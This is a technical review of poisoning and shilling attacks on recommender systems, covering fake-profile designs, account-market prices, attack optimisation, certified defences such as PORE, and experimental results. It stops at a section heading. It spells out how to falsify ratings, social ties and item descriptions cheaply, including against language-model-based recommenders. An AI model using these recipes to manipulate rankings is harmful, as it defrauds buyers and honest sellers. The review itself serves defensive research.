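# Adversarial manipulation of recommender systems that combine several data sources: attacks, data-integrity risks and defences

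## How recommenders combine data sources, and who can tamper with each

A recommender system is software that searches a catalogue too large for anyone to browse and picks the items a particular user is most likely to want, such as films on a streaming service, products in a shop or posts in a social feed. It learns mainly from interaction records, which are logs of users' actions on items, such as ratings, clicks and purchases. Many systems now also learn from other data, including who follows whom, which products sell together, what a product looks like, and what its seller and buyers have written about it.

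Most of this data comes from outside the company that runs the system, and some of the people who supply it have a stake in the result. Sellers, for example, sell more of a product when it ranks higher. *Manipulating Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes perhaps the simplest method, paying a crowd a small fee per rating to praise one's own products or criticise a competitor's. Data poisoning means adding false data to a model's training data so that the trained model makes the errors the attacker wants. Its oldest form in this field is profile injection, or shilling, in which the attacker registers fake accounts and gives them a history of behaviour designed to change what other people see.

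### From interaction records to scores

Ratings form a table with a row for each user, a column for each item, and a value wherever a user has rated an item. Nearly all the cells are empty. The recommender predicts values for the empty cells and shows each user the *k* unseen items with the highest predictions. Methods differ in how they make the predictions.

A neighbourhood method predicts a user's ratings from those of similar users. Suppose Ana liked films A and B, and the system finds two people, Ben and Chloe, whose ratings agree with hers. Both gave high marks to film D, which Ana has not seen. The system predicts her rating of D by averaging theirs, with more weight on the rating from whoever is more similar to her. A fake account that copies Ana's tastes also becomes her neighbour, and its rating of the attacker's film then counts just as Ben's does.

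Instead of searching for neighbours, matrix factorisation gives every user *u* a vector p(u) and every item *i* a vector q(i), each a short list of numbers. It predicts the rating by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results, written r̂(u,i) = p(u) · q(i). With two numbers each, a user at (0.9, 0.1) and a film at (0.8, 0.3) get 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. Training adjusts all the vectors to minimise the sum of squared errors on the known ratings. The numbers have no preset meaning, though one of them may end up tracking something like a taste for comedy. Training fits fake users along with real ones, so false ratings do their damage by shifting q(i), which every user's prediction for the item depends on.

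Graph methods represent the same table as a network. *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems* (2018) describes attacks on a version in which users and items are nodes, and each rating is a line between them, weighted by the score. A random walk starts at Ana and keeps returning to her, and the items it visits most often become her recommendations. A graph neural network uses the same network but learns a vector for each node by repeatedly combining the vectors of its neighbours. After one round, Ana's vector reflects the items she has rated. After two, it also reflects the people who rated those items, and after three, the other items those people liked. The effect of a false rating therefore spreads, in weakened form, to users several steps away from the fake account.

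### Adding other kinds of data

In *A Survey on Multimodal Recommender Systems*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for using more than interaction records. Most users have interacted with only a small fraction of the catalogue, so predictions rest on little evidence (data sparsity), and a new item or user has no history at all (the cold start problem). Any data other than interaction records is called side information. For example, a product's photograph and description are available as soon as a seller lists it, before anyone has clicked on it.

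Recommenders usually convert images into vectors with a pretrained network, such as one trained to classify photographs, and text into vectors with a language model. An encoder, typically matrix factorisation or a graph neural network, then infers user preferences from these vectors and the interaction records. The system can combine the vectors early and compute one score, or compute a score for each source and add the scores at the end.

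Relational data describes connections between users or between items. A social recommender moves a user's vector closer to those of their friends, on the assumption that friends share tastes. An item graph links products that people view or buy together. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples (film, directed by, person), so two films with the same director are closely linked even if no user has watched both. In the newest designs, a language model receives item titles and descriptions in its prompt and produces the ranking itself.

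A heterogeneous recommender learns from more than one kind of data. Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) use the term more narrowly in *Planning Data Poisoning Attacks on Heterogeneous Recommender Systems in a Multiplayer Setting*, a study of several sellers attacking the same system in turn. They mean a recommender built on exactly three data sources: interaction records, a social network of users and an item correlation graph. Their definition excludes images, text and knowledge graphs, which the broader one covers.

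The social network X has made its live recommender partly open to inspection. It released its ranking code on January 20, 2026, as PPC Land reported, and updated it in May. The notes to the code (X, 2026) describe a feed that draws candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, uses the user's history of likes, replies and shares to predict how likely the user is to take each of some fifteen actions on each post. The final score is a weighted sum of those probabilities, with positive weights for actions such as likes and reposts and negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports. The follow graph therefore helps decide which posts are considered, while their ranking depends mostly on past engagement. Because the weights apply to predicted actions, the formula doesn't show how much each data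 source counts.

### Who can write to each source

When an attack needs accounts, getting them is the first expense. Platforms commonly ask for a phone number, and sellers offer one-off confirmations by text message. Bluewin's *What does a bot army cost?* reports average prices from the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index: 8 US cents for a Facebook account, 10 for X or Instagram, 11 for TikTok and 12 for Amazon. Prices vary more by country than by platform. The University of Cambridge, which runs the index, found prices in the US and UK almost as low as in Russia, and much higher in Japan and Australia because of SIM costs and photo ID rules. In the year to July 2025 the average was $4.93 in Japan and $0.26 in the US. The index's methodology page puts a typical confirmation nearer 50 cents, so a few cents is the low end. The page also cites a NATO-affiliated centre's figures for ready-made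 activity: €10 buys 90,000 views, 10,000 likes or 200 comments.

The table lists these prices alongside the other sources. Where no market price exists, the cost column gives a judgement of the effort required. The checks describe common practice in general terms because platforms publish little about the ones they run.

| Data source | Who can write to it | Cost of a false entry | Usual checks | Integrity failure |
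|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction records | Anyone with an account | About 0.1 euro cent for a bought like; the price of the goods where only purchases count | Phone confirmation, detectors for odd behaviour | Fake demand passes for real demand |
| Social ties | Anyone with an account, though mutual friendship needs the other side's consent | An account, plus the effort of winning followers or friends | Removal of spam accounts, blocks, limits on mass following | Fake accounts' choices reach users as the choices of friends |
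| Links between items | Anyone whose clicks the platform logs | The clicks that create the link | Mostly those on interaction records | An obscure item attaches itself to a popular one |
| Knowledge graph | Contributors to the outside databases that feed it | Little where anyone may edit; a good deal where editors check | Review at the outside source, if any | A false fact places an item among items unrelated to it |
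| Images | The seller or creator | Close to nothing | Moderation for banned content | A picture that looks normal to people gives the model misleading features |
| Reviews | Anyone with an account, or only buyers | About 5 euro cents for a bought social media comment | Purchase requirements, spam filters | Invented opinions become part of an item's profile |
| Titles and descriptions | The seller | Close to nothing | Listing rules, moderation | Wording aimed at the model lifts an item above better ones |

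Item text, the last row, has quickly become more important. When Nguyen and colleagues listed attackers' tools in 2024, they included fake users, ratings, item co-occurrences, knowledge-graph links and images, but not item text. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) treats altered descriptions as a main line of attack, because recommenders built on language models rely more heavily on item descriptions. The adversary in *GuardAgent* (2026) is a merchant who edits the text of a listing, which requires no fake account. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) adds that such text attacks need few resources, work without inside knowledge and often carry over from one model to another.

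The checks listed in the table may not work. In a 2025 test on seven large platforms, reported in Small Wars Journal, more than 30,000 inauthentic accounts delivered over 100,000 bought interactions with limited detection. One fake account can usually tamper with several of the data sources in the table, since it can click, follow and review.

### What attackers want, know and can afford

Targeted attacks promote or demote chosen items, while untargeted attacks lower the quality of recommendations in general. In *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024) explain that individual vendors want to promote their own products or demote a competitor's, while general degradation would suit a competitor of the platform. Most of the research is on promotion. Some promotion attacks target a particular group of users, which saves money because the attacker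 doesn't waste fake accounts promoting an item to people who would never buy it.

How much the attacker knows matters a great deal, but the terms for this are used inconsistently. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model and its parameters. A black-box attack, strictly, is made without knowledge of the model's design, parameters or training data. Grey-box attacks fall between the two, but definitions vary. In *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*, the term means that the attacker knows the algorithm but not its parameters, whereas Nguyen and colleagues use it for an attacker with limited knowledge who can only inject fake users and their ratings. Recent papers also use "black-box" more loosely. In *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026), the attacker cannot see the model or its prompt but can observe some of the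 real interaction data and make a limited number of queries. Whether that is realistic depends on the platform, since attackers can learn a lot from public reviews but nothing from purchase histories that are kept private. An attacker without access to the model commonly trains a surrogate model to predict how the real system will react, and uses it to design the false data.

Platforms occasionally publish some of the information that attackers would otherwise lack. An earlier release of Twitter's code included the weights on predicted actions. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute warned that people might use these weights to game the ranking, but noted that platforms change such weights often.

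The attack budget is the number of fake users, actions or edits an attacker can use. Researchers often set it at 1% of genuine users, but Wang and colleagues object that this is expensive and that real attackers are usually weaker than the ones in papers. On a service with ten million users, 1% is 100,000 accounts. Confirming them by phone at ten cents each would cost about $10,000, which a determined seller could afford. Running 100,000 accounts that do not resemble one another is probably harder, since large injections tend to leave detectable traces. For that reason, researchers usually also cap the number of actions per fake account, and many attacks are made less effective so that they are harder to detect.

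Poisoning attacks act during training and change what the model learns, while evasion attacks change the inputs to a model that has already been trained. In an online marketplace, false purchase records that enter the next round of training skew recommendations for many users over a long period. An edit to one listing, or to one user's browsing history, changes what the current model shows until someone reverses the edit. Researchers write the poisoner's task as one optimisation nested inside another, because each choice of false data produces a differently trained model. The two categories overlap for text. A doctored description works as evasion today and as poisoning once the platform retrains on it, and Wang and colleagues classify as data poisoning an attack that they describe as acting in the test phase. Federated training, in which users' devices compute the updates to a shared model,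 also lets an attacker upload false updates directly, which is a separate problem from false data and has its own literature.

Defenders can filter out suspicious accounts and records before training, or make the model less sensitive during training to any that remain. Adversarial training takes the second approach by training the model on deliberately altered data or parameters until small changes have little effect. Certified robustness, which is stronger and rarer, is a proof that an output cannot change by more than a stated amount under any attack within a stated limit.

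### Measuring an attack

Hit ratio at *k* is the share of users whose first *k* recommendations contain the target item. If 40 of 1,000 users see it in their top ten, the hit ratio at 10 is 4%. *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems* (2025) counts only genuine users who have not yet interacted with the target. If 200 of the 1,000 already own the product and so never see it recommended, the same attack scores 40 out of 800, or 5%. Papers may count different users, so comparing their hit ratios requires care. With several target items, Wang and colleagues average over the items as well as the users.

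NDCG at *k* (normalised discounted cumulative gain) also takes account of position. An item in position *m* contributes 1/log₂(m + 1), and the total is divided by the highest possible total to give a result between 0 and 1. For a single target item, NDCG is 1 in first place, 0.5 in third and about 0.30 in ninth. An attack that moves the item from ninth to first more than triples the NDCG but leaves the hit ratio at 10 unchanged. A high NDCG for target items means that the attack succeeded. When calculated for the items users went on to choose, NDCG measures the quality of the recommendations, which an untargeted attacker tries to reduce.

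Some papers instead report prediction shift, the average rise in the target item's predicted rating. This can mislead, because the predicted rating can rise a lot without the item reaching any user's recommendation list.

### Three signals and one threshold

A small invented case shows why extra data sources cut both ways. A recommender scores each item for a user as a weighted sum of three signals between 0 and 1: interactions with weight 0.5, friends' activity with weight 0.3, and match of content with weight 0.2. For one item the signals stand at 0.20, 0.10 and 0.30. Its score is

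0.5 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.19.

Entry to the user's list takes 0.30, so the attacker has to find another 0.11.

An attacker who can falsify only interactions must raise that signal by 0.11 / 0.5 = 0.22, from 0.20 to 0.42. Had the system used interactions alone, with the same threshold, a rise of 0.10 would have been enough. The added sources have more than doubled this attacker's task, because false clicks now account for only half of the score. (A rise of 0.20, incidentally, would give a prediction shift of 0.10 and no change at all in the hit ratio.)

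An attacker who can write to all three sources needs to raise each by only 0.11. The total falsification is larger, 0.33 rather than the 0.22 needed in a single source, but each change is half the size and so harder to detect by monitoring one source at a time. Fake accounts can reduce the effort further. If they befriend the user and then click on the item, the same clicks raise the first two signals together, and an increase of about 0.14 in both is enough.

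A seller with no fake accounts can still rewrite the description. Content has the smallest weight, so its signal must rise by 0.55, from 0.30 to 0.85, a large change that may be out of reach if the system measures content well. But rewriting takes the seller almost no effort, and this attack would be impossible in a system that used only interactions. In general, if each unit of change in a source takes a fixed amount of resources, an attacker does best to put everything into the source that takes the least relative to its weight, as long as its signal has room to rise. Adding a source therefore exposes the system to attackers who can easily write to it, even though it protects against those who cannot write to it.

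In their survey, Wang and colleagues list social relations, text and images among the defences, as extra signals that help a model withstand false clicks. They also list attacks on each of those kinds of data.

Real systems learn how much weight to give each source instead of using a fixed sum, so a source can have little influence on the recommendations. *Are Multimodal Embeddings Truly Beneficial for Recommendation?* (2025) tested this by replacing the image and text vectors in existing recommenders with meaningless ones. Most of the models relied on the real vectors, but two well-known simple ones, VBPR and BM3, performed about as well without them. Most models still performed well when only the images were removed, which suggests that they relied mainly on text. Doctored images can't harm a model that ignores images, but genuine images don't protect it against fake clicks either. Whether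 more sources protect or expose a system therefore depends on how much weight each one carries, how hard it is to falsify, and whether the same attacker can reach several at once.

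## What theory proves about manipulation and its limits

In the three-signal example the weights were fixed, so a line of arithmetic gave the cheapest attack. Against a system that learns its weights, the attacker faces the nested, or two-level, optimisation mentioned earlier, which Wang and colleagues write in its standard form:

D_M = arg max L_attack(D, D_M, Θ*)

subject to Θ* = arg min L_rec(f(D, D_M))

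D is the genuine data, which in their definition includes text and images as well as interaction records, and D_M is the false data. The recommender f has parameters Θ, such as its user and item vectors. The second line describes the platform's training, which finds the parameters Θ* that minimise L_rec, a measure of how badly the model fits the genuine and false data together. The first line describes the attacker, who picks the false data that maximises L_attack, for example the target item's rank after training. The attack budget limits the attacker's choice of false data.

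Solving this exactly is hopeless for any realistic system. Testing one candidate for D_M means training the recommender again, and there are far too many candidates. A single fake user who rates 30 films out of 1,682 can choose them in about 10^64 ways, before deciding on the scores. Attackers therefore alternate: they train a model, usually a surrogate, on the current false data, adjust the false data to do better against that model, and train again. *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (2024) traces the shift from attacks built by hand-written rules to attacks that solve the two-level problem approximately with gradients. (With several rival sellers, each one's best choice also depends on what the others inject.)

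These methods find good attacks but can't rule out better ones, so experiments give only a lower bound on the damage an attacker could do. An upper bound would be more useful to a platform, but showing that one holds for every possible attack requires a proof.

### Earning influence before using it

Resnick and Sami (2007), in *The influence limiter*, proposed a recommender in which accounts have to earn the power to change predictions. Their summary, *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describes the mechanism for one target user, say Ana. Ratings arrive one at a time. When another account rates a film, the system records how far that rating moved its prediction for Ana. If Ana later rates the film herself, the system checks whether the move brought the prediction closer to her real opinion, and raises or lowers the account's credit accordingly. It then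 scales down the influence of the account's next rating so that the most harm it could do is no larger than the account's accumulated credit plus a small starting allowance, c/n.

No account can do more harm than the good it has already done plus c/n, so n fake accounts together can't add more than c to the total error across all items. Resnick and Sami call such a system (n, c)-robust. The proof assumes a cap on the number of fake accounts and some mild technical conditions on the attack, but it assumes nothing about how many of the other raters are honest.

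Suppose c is 1 and n is 100, so each account starts with an allowance of 0.01. Before a fake account can promote a bad film in a way that would add 0.25 to Ana's error, it must have reduced her error on other films by 0.24. A seller might accept this requirement, since rating unrelated films accurately takes little effort and one successful promotion may be all the seller wants. Resnick and Sami chose to limit net damage rather than damage to any single item because this lets the system give informative raters more influence over time. They also count only the immediate effect of a rating, though a false rating can distort later predictions too. They consider this a more acute threat in recommenders than in prediction markets, because collaborative filtering algorithms are well known and an attacker can work out the later effects in advance.

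Genuine newcomers start with the same small allowance, so the system ignores part of what they know. The 2007 analysis showed that the information lost from each genuine rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c). Resnick and Sami (2008), in *The information cost of manipulation-resistance in recommender systems*, then proved that any (n, c)-robust system must, in the worst case, discard about that much information from every genuine rater. Their proof uses fake accounts that rate at random. It takes many ratings to distinguish such an account from an informed rater with high confidence. Until then, a robust system has to limit the fake account's influence, so it limits the informed newcomer's influence too.

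Because of the logarithm, the loss grows fairly slowly as the number of fake accounts rises. With c at 1, protecting against 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100 only doubles the loss. But if attackers can create accounts without limit, a robust system has to discard everything genuine raters contribute. Any guarantee of this type therefore requires some barrier to creating accounts, such as phone confirmation, even though ten cents an account may look like a weak one.

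In *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, Christiano (2016) proved a guarantee for a related problem, in which users repeatedly decide whether to deal with one another. His protocol limits the damage from each malicious user and protects every group of honest users at once, even groups with incompatible tastes. He describes existing reputation systems as a patchwork that relies on secret algorithms, low stakes, or side information to spot malicious users. The systems that rely on side information use extra data as a defence, but without a proof that it works.

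### Diluting false ratings

In *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, Yan and Van Roy (2009) study which recommenders are robust by design, whereas Resnick and Sami added a limiter on top of a recommender. They consider systems that learn a probability for every possible set of ratings across all products. They call a system linear if the distribution it learns from two batches of accounts combined is the average of the distributions it would learn from each batch alone, weighted by batch size. Kernel density estimation, for example, is linear because each account contributes a small mound of probability around its own ratings, and the system averages the mounds.

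Let r be the share of accounts that manipulators control, and t the number of products Ana has rated. For every linear system,

average distortion ≤ (1/t) × ln(1/(1 − r)).

Distortion here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It compares each prediction for Ana with the one she would have received without the false data. The bound holds even if the manipulators coordinate, know the algorithm and have seen every genuine rating.

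The proof relies on the averaging, which leaves the genuine accounts a weight of 1 − r in the mixture. False data can therefore reduce the probability of any set of tastes to no less than 1 − r times its value under the genuine data alone. This caps the total divergence at ln(1/(1 − r)). A chain rule splits the total among the products that Ana rates one after another, so the cap on the average per product falls as she rates more. Informally, each rating is evidence about which population Ana resembles, and the fake population gradually has less influence on her predictions. The argument assumes that her tastes follow the pattern in the genuine data.

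Yan and Van Roy apply this result to a system that predicts likes and dislikes correctly 80% of the time. If manipulators supply 10% of the data, the system can still be right 75% of the time, provided each new user rates at least 21 products before receiving recommendations. When half the data is false, each new user must rate about 139 products for the same guarantee.

The guarantee limits the average distortion over products, and Yan and Van Roy state that it provides no useful limit for any particular one. Under their inequalities, if manipulators control 10% of the accounts and concentrate all the permitted distortion on one product, its predicted rating can shift by up to about 0.23 (root-mean-square) on a scale from 0 to 1, which is nearly a full star out of five. A much smaller shift would be enough to move an item onto someone's list if it had just missed the threshold.

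Neighbourhood methods lack even the average guarantee. In Yan and Van Roy's counterexample, each genuine profile has a false twin that agrees with it on everything the genuine user rated and gives wrong ratings to everything else. The twins match Ana's ratings as well as the genuine users do. A third of her nearest neighbours are genuine, a third are twins that give the right rating and a third are twins that give the wrong one, so the prediction is off by a third on every second product, however many products she rates.

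They also tested three methods on Netflix data, with 4,000 users as the genuine training set and 1,000 more for evaluation. They added 444, 1,714 or 4,000 fake profiles, making up 10%, 30% or 50% of all accounts. The fake profiles gave top marks to half of the 500 films. Kernel density estimation stayed below the theoretical limit, as did a naive Bayes model, for which a version of the bound holds as the data grows. The neighbourhood method far exceeded it. Robustness didn't reduce accuracy in this comparison, since naive Bayes had the lowest prediction error for users with long histories, though none of the three was competitive with Netflix's own system. The result is harder to apply to current designs such as graph neural networks, which don't average accounts in this way because false ratings also alter the vectors they compute for genuine users.

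### PORE: a vote among many recommenders

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023) avoided this restriction in *PORE* by treating the underlying recommender as a black box. Their method turns any recommender into one with certified robustness against untargeted attacks. They wanted to end what they call a cat-and-mouse game, in which each defence without a proof, including adversarial training, works only until someone designs an attack that defeats it.

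The platform draws a random subset of users and trains a small recommender on their ratings alone. That recommender suggests one item to each user in the subset and nothing to anyone else. The platform repeats this many times, counts each user's suggestions as votes, and shows that user the ten items with the most votes.

The protection comes from the subsets that contain no fake user. With 1,000 genuine users and one fake one, a random subset of 100 misses the fake with probability 0.90. With ten fakes, the probability drops to about 0.35. A recommender trained on a clean subset votes exactly as it would have without the attack, whatever the fake users rated.

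To get a guarantee, Jia and colleagues assume that the attacker controls every vote from subsets that contain a fake user. With one fake user, about 10% of the subsets that contain Ana are affected and the other 90% are clean. A rival can overtake a genuine item only if the attacker's votes make up the gap, so an item is safe if its share of the clean votes exceeds the rival's by more than 11 percentage points. With ten fake users, the required lead is over 100 points, which is impossible. Some guarantee still holds, because each small recommender has only one vote, and an attacker who wants to replace all ten of Ana's items must split the controlled votes among ten rivals. The formal proof is by contradiction. It shows that if fewer than the guaranteed number of items stayed on Ana's list, the vote totals would be inconsistent.

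Smaller subsets are more likely to contain no fake users. With 20 users in each instead of 100, a lead of 21 points is enough against ten fakes, but each recommender has only 20 people's ratings to learn from. There are far too many possible subsets to train a recommender on each, so the platform uses a sample, 100,000 in most of the experiments, and estimates the vote shares from it. In those experiments, the probability that any user's guarantee is wrong is at most 0.1%.

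The table shows accuracy without an attack on two public sets of film ratings. Precision is the share of the ten recommended films that appear among the ratings held back for testing. The last two rows are calculated from the theorem, not measured in experiments. They give the largest number of fake users at which the theorem could guarantee at least one of the ten films under ideal conditions.

| | MovieLens-100k | MovieLens-1M |
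|---|---|---|
| Genuine users | 943 | 6,040 |
| Subset size in the accuracy test | 300 | 1,000 |
| Precision, item-based method: single model / vote | 0.331 / 0.333 | 0.270 / 0.263 |
| Precision, Bayesian personalised ranking: single model / vote | 0.350 / 0.352 | 0.324 / 0.363 |
| Most fake users, at that subset size | 6 | 13 |
| Most fake users, at the default size of 200 or 500 | 10 | 27 |

Voting barely reduces precision, and for one method it improves it. The main drawback is the computation needed to train tens of thousands of models, so Jia and colleagues trained only 1,000 on the larger MovieLens-10M dataset. At the default subset sizes, the guarantee also disappears by the time fake users number roughly 1% of genuine users, the share that researchers commonly allow an attacker. It is still stronger than the earlier certificate for classifiers, which fell to zero on MovieLens-10M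 with a single fake user when Jia and colleagues adapted it to recommendation. They suggest that the guarantee would be stronger if it assumed a limit on ratings per fake account, since it currently allows each one to rate the entire catalogue. Computing the guarantee also requires clean ratings, which a platform doesn't have if its logs already contain fake users.

A more serious gap is that the theorem doesn't cover promotion. If it guarantees that six of Ana's ten films stay, the attacker can still aim for the other four places and needs only one. On MovieLens-100k at the default settings, a single fake user can reach about 21% of the subsets that contain Ana. Her tenth film can hold at most a tenth of the votes from the remaining subsets. That is about 8% of all votes, less than the share the fake user can reach, so the theorem can never certify that her list stays free of an attacker's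 item. *IndirectAD* (2025) reports successful promotion with fake profiles equal to 0.05% of users, which would be three accounts in a population the size of MovieLens-1M. Jia and colleagues leave to future work an upper bound on the number of genuine users who could be shown the target item.

### Where the proofs stop

The attacker's two-level problem covers every data source, since D_M can contain doctored photographs as well as false ratings. The guarantees cover much less. They extend to a data source only when the false data disappears if the platform leaves out the fake account that created it.

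False social ties may pass this test. If every false tie has a fake account at one end, a subset without fake accounts contains no false ties, and the argument behind PORE should still hold. But the platform would have to rebuild the social graph for each subset, using only that subset's data. The same applies to item links derived from users' clicks. Many systems would instead compute such a graph once, from everyone's data, and share it among all the small recommenders. A false link would then reach every one of them, leaving no clean votes.

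PORE's guarantee does not cover changes to knowledge-graph triples, images and descriptions, because these belong to items rather than accounts. Rewriting an item's description takes no fake users, so PORE would certify the whole recommendation list as unchanged, even though the new text would reach every recommender in the vote that used descriptions. Random sampling could help in principle, but the platform would have to sample facts or items as well as users, and the vote would need a new proof.

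Yan and Van Roy's bound fails at the same point. Their proof requires the genuine accounts' contribution to the mixture to stay intact, but an altered description also changes how the system interprets those accounts. They suggested that their probabilistic framework could use extra sources to become more robust, but they didn't prove this, and it makes sense only if manipulators can't write to the new source. The influence limiter might adapt more easily, since a system could keep a credit account for each seller's descriptions, as it does for each rater. But a seller who can open new shops cheaply would then have the same advantage that a rater gets from unlimited fake accounts.

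Certificates exist for other kinds of tampering. Jia and colleagues cite one from 2020 for factorisation machines, which predict from a list of features that can include item attributes. The certificate concerns discrete changes to those features, and Jia and colleagues don't count it as a guarantee against poisoning. There appears to be no certificate from 2025 or 2026 that covers false triples, images or text in a recommender's training data, let alone several sources at once, though new work appears so quickly that one could easily have been missed.

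## Laboratory experiments with fake user profiles

Where those proofs don't apply, knowledge about attacks comes mainly from experiments, nearly all of which follow the same procedure. A researcher takes a public dataset, such as the MovieLens film ratings, picks a few target items and trains a recommender on the genuine data. The researcher then adds the fake users as extra rows of the rating table, retrains the recommender and counts how many more genuine users are now recommended a target item. The recommenders in this section learn from interaction records alone, so the results give a baseline for systems that also use other data.

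### The parts of a fake profile

In a fake profile, the attacker rates up to three kinds of item and leaves the rest blank. The target item gets the highest possible score in a promotion attack and the lowest in a demotion attack. Selected items associate the target with, for example, famous films or the favourites of a particular audience. Filler items make the profile look like an ordinary user's and give it ratings in common with as many genuine users as possible. The classic hand-built attacks differ in how they treat the selected and filler items, and therefore in what the attacker has to know.

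| Attack | Selected items | Filler items | What the attacker must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Random items, scored around the average of all ratings | The overall average |
| Average | None | Random items, each scored around its own average | The average rating of every filler item |
| Bandwagon | Very popular items, highest score | As in the random attack | Which items are popular |
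| Segment | Favourites of one audience, highest score | Random items, lowest score | What that audience likes |
| Love/hate (demotion) | None | Random items, highest score | Almost nothing |

An online shop that displays average ratings and best-seller lists gives attackers nearly all the information they need for these attacks. If a service hides its average ratings, attackers have to guess them to carry out the average attack.

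The effect is easiest to calculate for a neighbourhood method that averages the ratings of similar users. Suppose two of Ana's neighbours have rated a film. One has a similarity of 0.8 to her and gave the film 2 out of 5, and the other has a similarity of 0.6 and gave it 3. The system predicts that Ana would give it

(0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 3) / (0.8 + 0.6) = 3.4 / 1.4 = 2.43.

If a fake account whose filler ratings give it a similarity of 0.9 rates the film 5, the prediction rises to (3.4 + 4.5) / (1.4 + 0.9) = 3.43. A second account like it raises the prediction to 12.4 / 3.2 = 3.88, and a third to 4.12. Each extra account raises the prediction by less, but many systems average only a fixed number of nearest neighbours, which helps the attacker. With a limit of two, the first fake account displaces the genuine neighbour with similarity 0.6, and the prediction becomes 3.59. The second displaces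 the other genuine neighbour, and the prediction becomes 5.

The attacker can get this close to Ana without knowing her ratings, because a profile that follows each film's average agrees moderately well with most people. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, found that the average attack was stronger than the random one against methods that compare users. Methods that compare items were much more resistant. These treat two films as similar if the same people gave them similar ratings, and they predict Ana's opinion from her own ratings of similar films. A fake account can't become her neighbour in such a system, so it can only make the target look similar to films she already likes.

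The segment attack promotes an item to a chosen audience by making it appear similar to items that audience likes. For example, fake users can give top marks to both the target and a set of well-loved horror films, and low marks to everything else. In *Toward Trustworthy Recommender Systems*, Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2007) found that this also worked against item-based methods, at least for the chosen audience. They found that the love/hate attack was very effective at demoting items in user-based systems, although it requires almost no knowledge.

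These rankings don't carry over to newer models. In *LLM-Based User Simulation for Low-Knowledge Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the hand-built attacks on standard and neural matrix factorisation, using three small Amazon datasets and one fake user for every 20 genuine ones. The average attack needs more knowledge than the random attack, but it had a lower hit ratio in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. For books, the segment attack had a hit ratio at 10 of 18.9% against the standard model and 2.0% against the neural one, where it was the weakest attack.

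The same experiment shows why prediction shift can be misleading. Against the standard model, the bandwagon and segment attacks both raised the target's predicted rating by about 0.6 stars, yet the bandwagon attack's hit ratio was only 7.3%. Gu and colleagues had no data on audiences, so they used popular items as the selected items in both attacks, which therefore differed only in their filler scores. The segment attack's low filler scores probably pushed competing items down, so the target could overtake them without a larger increase in its own rating.

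Many services log only clicks or purchases, so a fake user can't give anything a low score. In *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning*, Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) converted the MovieLens-1M dataset to this form by keeping only its five-star ratings. They then added 60 fake users, 1% of the total, who each chose the five target items and a random set of others. The share of genuine users with at least one target in their top 20 recommendations went from 6.14% to 6.20%, a change far smaller than the variation between runs.

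### Computing the ratings

Li, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Factorization-Based Collaborative Filtering*, replaced the hand-written rules with an approximate solution of the attacker's two-level problem. Training a matrix factorisation model ends when no small change to its vectors would reduce the error. Changing one fake rating slightly shifts these final vectors, and the equations that define them give the size and direction of the shift, so an attacker can calculate how each fake rating affects the target's predicted score. The method adjusts all the fake ratings in the direction that most helps the attacker, moves any that fall outside the permitted scale to its nearest end, retrains the model and repeats. Li and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the algorithm and every genuine rating, and they also designed a version that favours fake ratings resembling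 those of ordinary users.

Fang, Yang and colleagues adapted the idea to random walks in *Poisoning Attacks to Graph-Based Recommender Systems*. In the most favourable setting, adding fake users equal to 1% of genuine ones got a target item recommended to 580 times as many people, partly because so few had been shown it before. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020) returned to matrix factorisation in *Influence Function Based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*. They estimated which genuine users most influence other people's recommendations and designed the fake profiles to affect those users first.

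Deep neural recommenders lack the convenient equations of matrix factorisation. In *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021) trained a surrogate model whose objective also rewards recommending the target item, and used its predictions to choose filler items for one fake user at a time. To stop the profiles from looking alike, they lowered an item's chance of being chosen again once it had been used in a fake profile.

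Attackers can use reinforcement learning to create fake user profiles without knowing how the recommender system is designed. A program builds fake histories one action at a time, checks how often the system then recommends the target, and learns which choices worked. *PoisonRec* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced this approach.

Researchers have since used the older attacks as baselines for newer ones. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues reran several of them in *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (2026), targeting unpopular films from MovieLens-100k. Against matrix factorisation, the hit ratio at 10 was 0.18% without an attack, 0.62% with the bandwagon attack, 1.15% with the 2016 method and 1.34% with PoisonRec. Against one of the neural recommenders, however, the 2016 method did slightly better than PoisonRec.

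PoisonRec needs a lot of feedback, which live platforms restrict. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation*, point out that a platform can take hours or days to retrain and that an attacker doesn't know when it will do so. Their system, LOKI, therefore trains on a local simulator that combines the rankings of several surrogate models by weighted vote. Retraining even the simulator after every attempt would take too long, so LOKI estimates how much one extra training record would change the simulator's parameters. It also chooses among groups of similar items instead of individual ones, which greatly reduces the number of options.

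The LOKI attack targets recommenders that predict a user's next action from the order of earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues tested it on two datasets, including Amazon Beauty (22,363 users and 12,101 items), and report better results than with existing attacks. Although the paper's title describes the attack as practical, they assume that the attacker can read every user's complete activity history.

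### Promotion through a second item

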